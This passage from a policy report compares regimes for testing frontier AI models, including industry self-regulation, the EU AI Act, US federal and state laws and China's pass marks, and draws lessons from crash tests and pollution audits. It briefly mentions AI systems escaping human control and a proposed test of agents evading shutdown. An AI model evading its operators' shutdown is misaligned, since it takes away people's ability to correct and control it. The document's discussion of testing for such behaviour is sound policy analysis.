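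The authority could get some of FINRA's powers by contract, though only over the companies that sign. Members could agree in advance to pay fines, to let the authority publish failed tests, and to withhold any model that fails. They could also agree to give a year's notice before leaving, so a company couldn't leave on the day it got a bad result.

### Speed and expertise

Supporters of self-regulation argue that companies can act while governments are still debating. The federal plan for a regulator stalled, and the six signatories of the Accord set themselves a first deadline only three months after signing. Companies can also replace a test quickly when it stops being useful, as SWE-bench Verified did.

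The speed is less impressive if the promises are easy to keep. Hiring an auditor costs a large developer very little, and the Accord does not require the company to delay a model if the auditor finds a problem. The Standards Authority could impose more expensive duties, but it still has no confirmed launch. A body that can replace faulty tests in a week can also use that speed to drop inconvenient ones, unless it has to publish its reasons and let outsiders object.

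The argument from expertise is stronger. Developers employ many of the people who know how to get the best performance from a model, have the computing power to run large tests, and know about new capabilities months before anyone else. Without their help, a testing body would often test the wrong thing. But they can help without controlling the pass mark. Hassabis's original design partly separated help from control by taking most of the money from industry and giving independent experts a majority on the board.

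### Capture and access

A regulator is "captured" when it serves the industry it is supposed to control. The risk of capture is unusually direct here, because the companies would be choosing the limits for their own next models. According to Stan, Bill Gates and others said in September that self-regulation was not enough for AI.

Competition provides some protection. If Google proposed a threshold that its own model could meet but OpenAI's could not, OpenAI would object. But all three founders would benefit from a threshold just above the level that any of them expects to reach soon, and competition would not prevent that. Independent board members could, if the companies can't remove them or cut the budget after an unwelcome decision. FINRA is less vulnerable to pressure from an angry member because the member must keep paying its fees to stay in business.

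Evaluators have a similar problem, because a developer can decline to invite a critical one again. The authority could reduce this problem by assigning evaluators to companies and writing a standard contract that guarantees a minimum period of access and the right to publish. It could insist on these terms through its planned certification of auditors. Without them, certification could make the problem worse, because evaluators would need approval from an industry body as well as an invitation from the company.

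### The cartel objection

Smaller developers worry instead that the rules will be strict in ways that suit the largest companies. In September, Aidan Gomez, the head of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepted that AI needed safeguards, but wrote that the dispute was over "who writes them, who gets to participate and whose interests the rules are protecting".

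A safety test can keep out competitors. If a human trial costs $2 million, a company with $20 billion in revenue can easily afford it, while a start-up might have to abandon its model. Rules that favour closed models, such as a requirement that developers be able to withdraw a model after release, would also exclude every open-weight model, dangerous or not.

Hassabis's proposal meets part of the objection by exempting start-ups and giving open-source developers a place on the board. The reported plan for the authority is less reassuring, because developers outside the first round may later have to follow standards they had no part in writing. The founders could deal with this by publishing drafts, giving outsiders votes and subsidising testing for small companies.

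However, the exemption can't depend on size alone, because a small company with a model that helps people make biological weapons is as dangerous as a large one with the same model. Gomez's objection is a good reason to open up the rule-making, but not to leave capable models untested.

### Antitrust law

Cooperation between competitors can also be illegal. Crowell & Moring warned that the Accord's regular meetings might raise antitrust concerns, and noted that plaintiffs had already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development. The chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces antitrust law, helps lead the government's task force. His involvement may make federal action against the meetings less likely, but it doesn't stop private lawsuits.

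The antitrust risk depends on what the companies agree to do. A common method for measuring a model's virology skills carries less risk, because it leaves each company free to compete and lets buyers compare the results. In 2004 Congress limited the damages that courts can award against standards bodies that register and follow open procedures, but not against the companies that take part. An agreement to delay any model that fails is riskier, because it limits what competitors sell, and antitrust law exists to prevent such limits. The agreements that would restrain developers most are therefore the hardest for them to make privately.

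Two Supreme Court cases about the New York Stock Exchange suggest that public supervision could help protect an industry body from antitrust liability. In *Silver v. New York Stock Exchange* (1963), the exchange had ordered its members to cut their telephone lines to two outside dealers, without giving them a reason or a hearing. The court held the exchange liable, partly because the SEC had no power to review such decisions. In *Gordon v. New York Stock Exchange* (1975), the court allowed the exchange to fix its members' commission rates, normally a clear antitrust violation, because Congress had given the SEC power over the rates, which it had been using. A Standards Authority with no public regulator above it could not rely on the same defence if it told its members to hold back a dangerous model.

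## Will governments require common tests?

Unlike an industry body without legal powers, a government can force every developer to take the same safety test. As of early December 2026, though, the main European and American laws let each company choose its own tests. They require developers to have a testing process and disclose parts of it, and some let outsiders check it. The American government has ordered one common test, of hacking ability, but the test is secret and developers can decline to take it. China sets numerical pass marks for chatbots, though mostly for the content of their answers.

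| Regime | Who is covered | Testing required | Specific method named? | Who checks | What follows a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" | Evaluation, including attempts to make the model misbehave | No | The European Commission's AI Office | Orders to fix, restrict or withdraw the model; fines of up to €15 million or 3% of turnover |
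| CAISI agreements | Developers that sign | Tests agreed with CAISI | No | CAISI | Nothing automatic |
| US executive order of June 2026 | Developers that volunteer | A classified test of hacking ability | Yes, but it is secret | The National Security Agency | The government asks for early access |
| California's SB 53 | Frontier developers, with most duties on those earning over $500 million a year | Whatever the company's own framework promises | No | The state attorney general | Up to $1 million per violation |
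| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large frontier developers | Much the same as California | No | A new state office and the attorney general | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for repeat violations |
| FRONTIER Act (June 2026 draft terms) | Frontier developers earning over $500 million a year | Risk assessment under a published plan | No | Licensed private auditors and CAISI | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
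| China's rules for generative AI | Chatbots and similar services offered to the public | Questions covering 31 risks | Partly: the pass marks are fixed, but companies write the questions | The internet regulator | The service cannot launch |

The fines in the American rows are for companies that break their legal duties. None of these regimes automatically stops an American developer from releasing a model that gets an alarming score.

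### The European Union

The text of the EU's AI Act comes close to requiring a standardised test. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models with systemic risk to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". The Act presumes that any general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 computing operations poses systemic risk. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), developers of these models have to address five kinds of large-scale harm: cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, violations of basic rights, AI systems that escape human control, and disasters involving chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials.

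The Act does not name any of the protocols or tools. European standards bodies can write "harmonised" standards, and a developer that follows one is presumed to comply with the law. Until such a standard exists for general-purpose models, developers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The Code's chapter on safety and security asks companies to evaluate each model rigorously, bring in independent evaluators in most cases, and send a report to the AI Office. But the companies choose the tests and set their own levels of acceptable risk. Two developers could therefore test for biological risk with different questions, set different limits, and both comply.

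Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI are among the companies that signed the Code (Soares, 2026, *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*). Elon Musk's company signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta did not sign. Meta must still comply with Article 55, but it has to demonstrate its compliance in another way. A company that refuses to sign is therefore still subject to testing, but its results are harder to compare with those of other companies.

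Formal standards may take years to arrive. Delays in writing them were one reason the EU postponed another part of the Act, its rules for high-risk AI systems such as those used in hiring, to December 2027, and to August 2028 for systems built into regulated products. Updates can be slow too. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy et al., 2025) notes that the International Organization for Standardization reviews its standards every five years, and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, every three to 12. By contrast, OpenAI abandoned the coding test SWE-bench Verified after about 18 months.

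The Commission has been able to enforce the rules for general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. The AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and issue fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Commission can also restrict a model's access to the market. The maximum fine is €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore owe €1.5 billion, while a California penalty of $1 million would be trivial to it.

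The only known enforcement so far has been requests for information. The AI Office sent its first formal requests in late August (on the 29th according to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, or the 24th according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). One set covered safety, security and independent external evaluations. The Commission did not name the recipients, though its executive vice-president, Henna Virkkunen, reportedly confirmed that they included developers of some of the most advanced models. Another set went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If a company's answers are inadequate, the AI Office can itself evaluate the model under Article 92.

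Article 92 could give Europe a common test without a new law. If the AI Office ran the same evaluation on every model with systemic risk, it would have comparable results and the power to act on them. The main obstacle is capacity, because the evaluation unit had only 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*). It can also call on a panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser, Alessandro Abate of Oxford University (The Brussels Times, *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants*). Chloé Touzet of the AI risk non-profit SaferAI told Soares that regulators should concentrate on the few developers with the most capable models. That would also make the best use of a small team.

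### CAISI's voluntary agreements

The American government needs developers' consent to test their models. CAISI's agreements allow it to test a model before and after release, in classified facilities if necessary, and experts from other agencies can take part. CAISI says the agreements support "voluntary product improvements", and its announcement mentions no duty to delay a model after a bad result. The British institute also tests models by agreement with their developers.

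These agreements could still produce a common method. McCann (2026) reports in *The New Standard* that Microsoft is working with CAISI and NIST on adversarial tests, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, and that the aim is to share datasets, benchmarks and procedures across the industry. CAISI is well placed to develop such tests because it has access to models from five competing developers. If it ran the same test on all five developers' models, it could rank them on a dangerous capability even if the companies never published comparable scores.

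But CAISI has become a weaker candidate for this job during 2026. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes a centre with $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It dismissed one director within days in April, the next resigned after a few months, and it has had no permanent leader since. It has also stopped publishing its research, and in August members of Congress began asking why. (The centre's full name is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI.)

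In October the administration also planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, which cited The Information. Critics told the Associated Press that officials might alter or suppress findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought the centre might gain influence and money. Both could happen, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether the findings are still independent unless the centre starts publishing them again.

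No government has a ready-made test for AI agents that it could make compulsory. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press that there is still no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Older methods would check, for example, whether an agent had booked the right flight, but would miss a serious mistake it made along the way. A government that wanted to require a common agent test today would therefore have to wait for someone to design one, or accept one that checks only the final result.

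### The classified cyber test

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, sets up a common test with a fixed threshold. It directs federal agencies to build a classified benchmark of advanced cyber capabilities and decide what score makes a model a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides whether each model qualifies, after consulting other officials. The developer can then give the government access for up to 30 days before it releases the model to other "trusted partners", which the government helps to choose. These partners would use the model to find and fix weaknesses in important systems before a wider release.

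Every step is voluntary for the developer. The order also states that it does not authorise any compulsory licensing or approval of new models. If a model crosses the threshold, the government gets an early warning and some time to strengthen its defences, but no power to stop the release. The order covers only cyber capabilities, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would not be "covered" for that reason.

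The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* gives 1 August as the deadline for the benchmark and the voluntary framework. The administration finalised the framework in August (CBS News, *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, 2026) but had not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026).

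Secrecy keeps the questions out of models' training data and hides what American agencies know about attacking computers. But under the order, the government will share assessments with developers only "as appropriate". WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, warns that companies may learn little about how the government judged their models and will have limited ability to challenge the decision. The order also sets no deadline for the government to respond.

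The NSA helps to set the standard and decides which models meet it. Mingyan Liu argues in the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) that this leaves nobody outside government to catch technical mistakes. She proposes bringing in research centres that the government funds, such as MITRE's security centre and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and don't depend on money from AI developers. Government agencies would still make the final decision. Her proposal would slow the process, but it would allow some independent checking of a secret test, much as a confidential panel could check the secret questions in academic papers.

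The test could become harder to refuse over time. The law firm Ropes & Gray argues in *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) that the review periods and the trusted-partner system could become expectations that companies feel obliged to meet. A developer that refused the test might, for example, have trouble selling to the government or explaining its refusal in court after a cyberattack. In the earlier adoption model, these would count as penalties for refusal, even though the test would still be legally voluntary.

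Existing law deals mainly with harm that has already happened. Jay Clayton, who leads the government's AI task force, said the Federal Trade Commission or the Justice Department would handle any wrongdoing, CNA reported. The task force is also developing ways for companies to warn the government about hacks and other problems. Such warnings can reveal dangers that tests miss, but they don't give the government a reason to hold back a model that has not yet caused trouble.

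### California's approach

SB 53, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers of models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, and puts most of its duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report on each new frontier model. The law also requires:

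- a review of the framework every year, with updates where needed
- regular summaries, normally every quarter, of catastrophic risks from the company's internal use of its models
- reports of serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days
- protection for whistleblowers

Companies send the risk summaries and incident reports to the state's Office of Emergency Services and may not make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, as the law firm ZwillGen explains. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* argues that these repeated duties create continuing oversight, which a single check before launch would not.

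California's law lets companies choose their own tests, which may differ from their rivals'. The bill prescribes no particular standards for disclosures (California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, 2025). A company must explain whether and how it assesses catastrophic risks, which the law defines as those that could cause more than 50 deaths or injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

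This gives companies that want to limit their legal risk a reason to promise less, or to write their frameworks in vague terms. Suppose one company promises to hold back any model that raises the success rate in the 200-volunteer trial described earlier by more than 20 percentage points, while another sets its limit at 40. If both companies' models raise the rate by 25 points, the first company would break the law by releasing its model, while the second could release an equally dangerous one. Publishing the frameworks limits this problem only if customers, journalists or officials notice weak promises and object.

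An earlier version of SB 53 would have addressed part of the problem by requiring annual third-party audits. The California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee explained that the audits would check whether developers complied with their own safety protocols, and that the amendment allowed time for the new auditing industry to grow. The final law dropped the audits. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, points out that enforcement now depends on news reports, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. But the audits would have checked each company against its own protocols, so both companies in the example could have passed.

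### How SB 53 has worked so far

The law's supporters see it mainly as a way to collect evidence. *Trust but Verify*, a November 2026 Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, says that governments may lock in bad rules if they act too early and may leave people exposed if they wait. The report presents SB 53 as a compromise in which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, while public bodies get the power to check it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) first set out this approach for the state.

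The Carnegie team considers the law a critical first step, but thinks California still needs to strengthen its system for evaluating models and make sure the government receives enough information about serious incidents. It also leaves open some basic questions, including which companies the rules should cover and how detailed their frameworks should be. This suggests that a year after SB 53 passed, California had started to gather evidence but had not yet decided how to make evidence from different companies comparable. The team knows the field well but isn't entirely independent of it, because by the time the report appeared, one of its writers had moved to Anthropic and another to the state office that receives companies' reports.

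California lawmakers have also considered how to organise outside checks on AI. As introduced in 2025, SB 813 proposed that the attorney general license private organisations to certify AI developers. Certified developers would get some protection from lawsuits over injuries. This would give companies a strong reason to seek certification, but the private organisations might compete for their business by setting easy standards. AB 1405 proposed a public register of AI auditors and a way to report misconduct by them. In these early versions, neither bill named a test for a dangerous capability. Both were attempts to make the checkers more trustworthy, which would help with any test the state later chose.

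### New York, Illinois and a federal bill

The RAISE Act will bring a similar system to New York on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish their safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state within 72 hours, a much shorter deadline than California's usual one. Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring independent audits from 2028. The audits will be more useful if auditors have to judge whether a company's tests are good enough, as well as whether it ran the ones it promised.

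These laws are similar enough that a developer could prepare one set of documents for several governments. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares American and international rules, finds that the same measures appear repeatedly, including a safety framework, public disclosure of it and an assessment of the model's risks. But the laws have become more alike in the paperwork they require than in the measurements behind it, so two companies could satisfy all these governments without having results from any of the same tests.

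Congress may replace the state laws. Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July 2026, and its backers include Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The bill would set national rules for safety plans, incident reports and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reported that the bill was still waiting for a committee hearing in mid-September, that Obernolte hoped for one in November, and that he thought a combined AI package might be ready for a floor vote in December. No AI bill from the package had reached the House floor by mid-September.

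Obernolte and Trahan's June discussion draft shows how strict a federal audit could be. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) describes licensed auditors who would visit the largest developers every six months, with full access to their records, staff and systems. Companies that failed to comply could owe up to $1 million per violation per day. Before releasing a model, the developers would also have to disclose the risks they had assessed, the results and their response.

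The draft would also give CAISI a legal basis and $300 million over three years, about ten times its current annual budget. That might do more for common testing than the audits, which would again check companies against their own safety plans. A well-funded CAISI could develop tests for all the large developers and train the auditors to use them.

In exchange, the bill would take away most of the states' power over how developers build AI. Trahan's office said it would "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. One national rule is better for comparing companies than several state rules, if it is at least as strong. But under the June draft, the audits and the limits on states would both expire after three years unless Congress renewed them. If it didn't, the states would have to rebuild their own systems after a three-year gap.

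### What governments have agreed internationally

The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science brings together government testers from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, South Korea, Singapore, the UK and the United States. It could supply a method that several governments adopt, though it doesn't make law itself. Its members have so far agreed on general principles, which the UK institute sets out in *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*. Under these principles, testers should decide what they want to learn before they start, describe their methods well enough for others to repeat the work, check for errors, report each evaluation separately and state how uncertain the results are. They should also test in different languages, because safeguards may work less well in some than in others.

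The principles would remove many of the gaps that Reed and colleagues found in company reports, but they would not lead governments to use the same test, because the Network's members left the most practical matters open. They had not settled which measurements to prioritise, how much testers should reveal about dangerous methods, how to test a complete AI system as well as the model inside it, or how flexible a report template should be. The Network's later best-practice document recommends automated tests for their consistency, but a government that wanted to make one compulsory would still have to choose which one.

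In the Network's first joint test, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean teams evaluated Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on general knowledge, made-up answers and performance in several languages. They found that small differences in method, and in how a provider had optimised the model to run efficiently, could change the results. Two competent laboratories can therefore get different scores for what appears to be the same model.

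A later exercise covered ten languages, including Kiswahili, Telugu and Farsi, and compared AI graders with human ones. The two sometimes disagreed about whether an answer was acceptable, so a score could depend on whether a human or an AI graded it. In July 2025 the Network went on to test AI agents on fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity. The participants concentrated on problems with the testing because they considered agent testing too immature to support firm conclusions about the models.

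These exercises are good evidence that a law would have to specify the model version, the tools and time it gets, the number of attempts and the grading rules, as well as the questions. Someone would also need to run trials in several laboratories to find how much the scores vary. If the same model's score differs by 8 points between laboratories, for example, a regulator can't treat a score 3 points above the limit as clear proof of danger. The joint tests used mostly ordinary or moderately sensitive tasks, so they can't show how much scores would vary on a test of biological weapons skills.

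### China's pass marks

China has gone further than Western governments in setting numerical requirements for a test. Companies that offer generative AI services capable of influencing public opinion must assess the services' safety and register with the authorities before launch. A national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, describes how to do this. It developed from a 2024 technical document, which required each company to build a bank of at least 2,000 questions covering 31 risks and to check a sample of at least 1,000. At least 90 per cent of the sampled answers had to be acceptable.

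The 2024 document also required a service to refuse at least 95 per cent of the test questions it should not answer, and no more than 5 per cent of those it should. The second limit prevented a service from passing by refusing everything.

The Chinese rules show that a government can tie a launch to a numerical result. They do less to make results comparable, because each company writes its own questions and could make them easier than a rival's. Most of the 31 risks, such as banned political content, discrimination, commercial misconduct and privacy violations, have little to do with catastrophe. A model could pass with high marks and still be very good at breaking into a power company's computers. China's separate AI Safety Governance Framework covers weapons and loss of control, but it is guidance and requires no test for either.

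Under these rules, companies that offer registered services in China must have run at least some safety tests to get permission, even if, like DeepSeek and Alibaba, they publish little about their testing. DeepSeek did include safety results with its 2025 *Nature* paper on the R1 model, but people outside China still have little information about dangerous capabilities.

An agreement between the United States and China would do the most to reassure developers in both countries that a limit also applied to their rivals. In September 2026 the two governments announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for communicating about incidents. The channel can work without a shared test because it deals with things that have already gone wrong. To create a shared test, the governments would have to agree on what to measure and how to verify it, and neither is likely to show the other its classified cyber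 benchmark. It might be easier to start with less secret tests, such as whether an agent evades its operator's attempts to shut it down.

### Why governments prefer a process to a named test

Lawmakers have good reasons to require a process rather than specific tests. A named test can stop being useful as quickly as SWE-bench Verified did. Companies also know their own models best and may notice a new danger that no official test covers. A rule that requires them to look for any serious danger would apply to it immediately, while a fixed list of tests would have to be amended first. Ziosi and colleagues similarly argue that company frameworks can adapt more quickly than formal standards and deal with dangers that the standards' writers had not considered.

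Process rules are also easier to pass. Governments can adopt them before scientists agree on the right test, and companies object less to publishing a framework they have already written. An early draft of California's SB 53 even had to allow time for enough auditors to exist. If lawmakers had insisted on a perfect common test, they might not have passed any law.

When each company designs its own tests, the results are hard to compare. Ziosi and colleagues found that company frameworks often omit the reasons for their thresholds and don't explain how a test result relates to the severity and likelihood of harm. A regulator then has to examine each company's method separately. If seven developers each designed a test for each of the EU's five kinds of large-scale harm, the AI Office's 36 evaluators would have to understand 35 different tests. With common tests they would have to understand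 only five, and could use the time saved to check whether companies ran them properly.

Process rules also do little to ease competitive pressure, because a company can't count on its rivals facing the same limit if each one chooses its own test and threshold. An audit doesn't solve this if the auditor checks only whether the company kept its own promises. This weakness matters more for preventing catastrophe than the extra work for regulators does, because the developers under the most competitive pressure have the strongest reason to choose a lenient test.

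A law could require every frontier developer both to run a small set of common tests, which a technical body would update, and to look for other dangers in whatever way suits its model. The common tests would be a minimum, and a company whose model scored low on them would still have to act on other evidence of danger. Drug regulators already do roughly this when they require certain standard tests but also expect companies to report any other sign of harm.

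Cybersecurity is the most practical place to begin, because software can often check whether an attack worked and the American government has already ordered a benchmark. Biology would take longer because its tests involve human trials and secret material. In either field, the testing body would need enough staff to repeat companies' results and enough independence to publish unwelcome ones. It would also need to test the models of developers that don't volunteer, including those that let anyone download their models.

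On current evidence, compulsory audits are likely to spread before compulsory common tests. Illinois has set a date for audits and the FRONTIER Act would require them nationally, while no comparable law specifies a test of dangerous capability. A common test is more likely to come from an agency using powers or access it already has. The European AI Office could create one by evaluating every model with systemic risk in the same way, and the NSA's benchmark could become one if developers came to feel that they had to take it. The AI Office's test would put more pressure on developers, because the office could order changes to a model that did badly, whereas the NSA could only ask to see it early.

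## What happened when other industries adopted standard tests?

Tests and audits in other industries have had different results. Car crash ratings led manufacturers to build safer cars. A voluntary code spread through the chemical industry, but American companies that adopted it did not cut pollution any faster than other companies. Auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat often reported false pollution readings until researchers changed who chose and paid them. Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests and lowered emissions only during them.

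### Car crash tests

The American road safety regulator began crashing new cars into a wall and publishing the results in the late 1970s, and it turned them into star ratings in the 1990s. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), which insurers fund, added its own frontal test in 1995. Similar programmes followed in Europe, Japan and Australia. Cars must meet separate legal minimums, but no law requires a good rating. IIHS publishes bad results as well as good ones, and it usually buys its test cars from dealers so that manufacturers can't send specially strengthened ones.

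By about 2010, nearly every new car did well in the frontal crash test run by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), but people were still dying in frontal crashes. Canadian Underwriter's *Full Frontal Crashes* describes how IIHS studied real crashes to find out why. In 24 per cent of them, only the outer edge of the car's front had hit something, such as a tree or another car, so the main crash-absorbing structures did little. In another 24 per cent, the overlap was closer to that in the test. About half of the belted people seriously injured in those crashes were in cars that had crashed at much higher speeds than IIHS used, and whose safety cages had let other parts push in. Manufacturers had designed for the test, and some cars protected people less well in more severe crashes.

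In 2012 IIHS introduced a "small overlap" test, in which a quarter of the car's width hits a rigid barrier at 40 miles per hour. The first 11 cars tested were all luxury or near-luxury models, and only three scored "good" or "acceptable". Manufacturers responded by stiffening the frame around the driver and extending the protective structures towards the car's outer edges.

Some carmakers strengthened only the side of the car that the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS) tested. In 2016 IIHS crash-tested the passenger's side of seven small SUVs that had good ratings on the driver's side, and only one did well enough for a good rating. IIHS began rating the passenger's side the following year.

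Car ratings are unusual because researchers can compare them with deaths. *IIHS small overlap frontal crash test ratings and real-world driver death risk* compares the number of drivers killed in frontal crashes per driver involved in a police-reported crash, adjusting for the driver's age and sex, the vehicle's type and weight, and the number of vehicles in the crash. Drivers of good-rated vehicles were 12 per cent less likely to die than drivers of poor-rated ones. The reduction was 11 per cent for acceptable vehicles and 5 per cent for marginal ones, though the 5 per cent difference could have been due to chance. Collision Repair Magazine reported a 6 per cent reduction for good-rated vehicles across all kinds of crashes.

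The result counts deaths per crash, so it doesn't simply reflect careful owners crashing less often. Good-rated cars may still have had other improvements that saved lives, and IIHS was evaluating its own test. But an earlier study of the older frontal test, *Relationships of frontal offset crash test results to real-world driver fatality rates* (2005), also found a clear trend towards lower death rates in better-rated vehicles, although it did not hold in every group. IIHS also compared its side ratings with crash records, and its research chief told Automotive Fleet that the numbers confirmed "these are meaningful ratings". Teoh and Arbelaez (2022) later examined the individual measurements behind those ratings in *The association between data collected in IIHS side crash tests*.

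Frontal crash ratings predict deaths, but IIHS's *Driver death rates remain high for small cars, models with powerful engines* warns against using them to compare small cars with large ones. This is because each car hits a fixed barrier in the test, so its own weight determines the energy of the crash. A buyer who compared cars this way could choose a good-rated small car that protects its driver less well than a lower-rated large one.

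### The chemical industry's voluntary code

The American chemical industry adopted a code of conduct that had no outside test. The share of Americans who viewed the industry favourably fell from 30 to 14 per cent during the 1980s, the same decade that a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In October 1989 the main trade association created the code, called Responsible Care, and made it a condition of membership. Jennifer Nash notes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public and government distrust or consider unsafe. By 2000 the chemical industries of 45 countries had their own versions of Responsible Care, according to Moffet, Bregha and Middelkoop.

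The code contained more than 100 management practices but set no limit on pollution. Companies had to keep reducing their waste, for example, but each decided by how much. They assessed their own progress every year, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

King and Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested whether members of Responsible Care cut pollution faster than non-members. They used 1987 to 1996 data from the Toxics Release Inventory, a federal record of chemical emissions from American factories. The data covered 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies, of which 130 took part in Responsible Care in 1990 and 160 in 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, so a pound of the most dangerous counted as much as 5,000 pounds of a mild one such as isopropyl alcohol.

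Larger factories tend to emit more, and some products are dirtier to make than others, so King and Lenox estimated how much a factory of a given size would normally emit in each branch of the industry and each year. A factory's score was the difference between its actual emissions and this estimate. They averaged the scores of each company's factories, giving larger ones more weight, and measured how much the average improved from year to year.

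Members tended to be larger and better known than non-members, and they polluted more than similar companies. They also improved more slowly, by about 0.045 standard deviations a year. When King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between companies, members still did slightly worse, but the gap was no longer statistically significant. This comparison depends on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily miss an effect. The results are good evidence that the code did not speed up its members' progress, but only weak evidence that it slowed them down.

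The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half. After 1990 the yearly rate of reduction rose by about 11 percentage points for non-members but only about 2 for members. King and Lenox suggest that the code may have shifted public pressure from members to non-members. They also acknowledge that members may have reported their emissions more fully, and that the data don't cover other parts of the code, such as worker safety.

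*The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) explains why such codes are fragile. When one company fails to regulate itself, much of the harm falls on the whole industry, so each company is tempted to leave the effort to others. A dirty company can also join to look like a clean one. Outsiders could not easily tell the difference, because all members could claim to follow the same code.

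Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the industry responded to the research by saying it had since replaced the old codes with a new management system and added a compulsory security programme that outsiders would verify.

King and Lenox contrast Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which American nuclear companies set up after the 1979 Three Mile Island accident. The institute inspects its members and has twice passed its findings to the government's nuclear regulator, which in one case ordered a plant to shut down. Government regulation had also reduced competition between nuclear companies, so a careful company had less reason to fear losing business to a careless one.

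### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Since 1996 Gujarat has required many of its most polluting factories to submit a yearly environmental audit. For years the factories chose and paid their own auditors. An honest audit of a textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, but factories said they paid 24,000 on average, and a report could reportedly cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, some auditors probably didn't take the measurements at all.

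Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the state regulator to test a different system. Their experiment covered 473 factories around Ahmedabad and Surat. They picked 233 at random for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one. For two years the new system worked as follows:

- The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random.
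- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed fee, which was 45,000 rupees in the first year.
- Engineers from independent colleges measured a random 20 per cent of the readings again, without warning and usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

Towards the end, the engineers also re-checked some factories under the old system. Auditors had reported that 93 per cent of these plants were within the limit for airborne particles and that 73 per cent were just below it, but the engineers found 59 per cent over the limit. Across all pollutants, about 29 per cent of the old system's readings falsely showed a factory meeting the standard. The new system cut these false readings by about 80 per cent, to roughly 5 per cent of all readings.

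Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more honestly under the new one. The improvement therefore came from changing the auditors' incentives, not from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

Factories under the new system also polluted less, with average emissions 0.21 standard deviations lower than the other group's when the researchers measured them about six months after the last audits. The fall was mainly in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. A few extremely dirty factories in the other group account for part of the difference, and limiting their influence reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* gives the reduction as 28 per cent for air and water together, which does not show how much weaker the evidence is for air.

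Nearly all the factories that cut their pollution had been far above the limit, and the share of readings within the limit barely changed. The way the regulator enforced the limit explains why. When it found pollution more than ten times the limit, it threatened to close the factory or had its power cut off in over 70 per cent of cases, compared with under 10 per cent for factories less than 50 per cent over. Honest audits thus changed the behaviour of factories that expected to be punished and had little effect on the rest.

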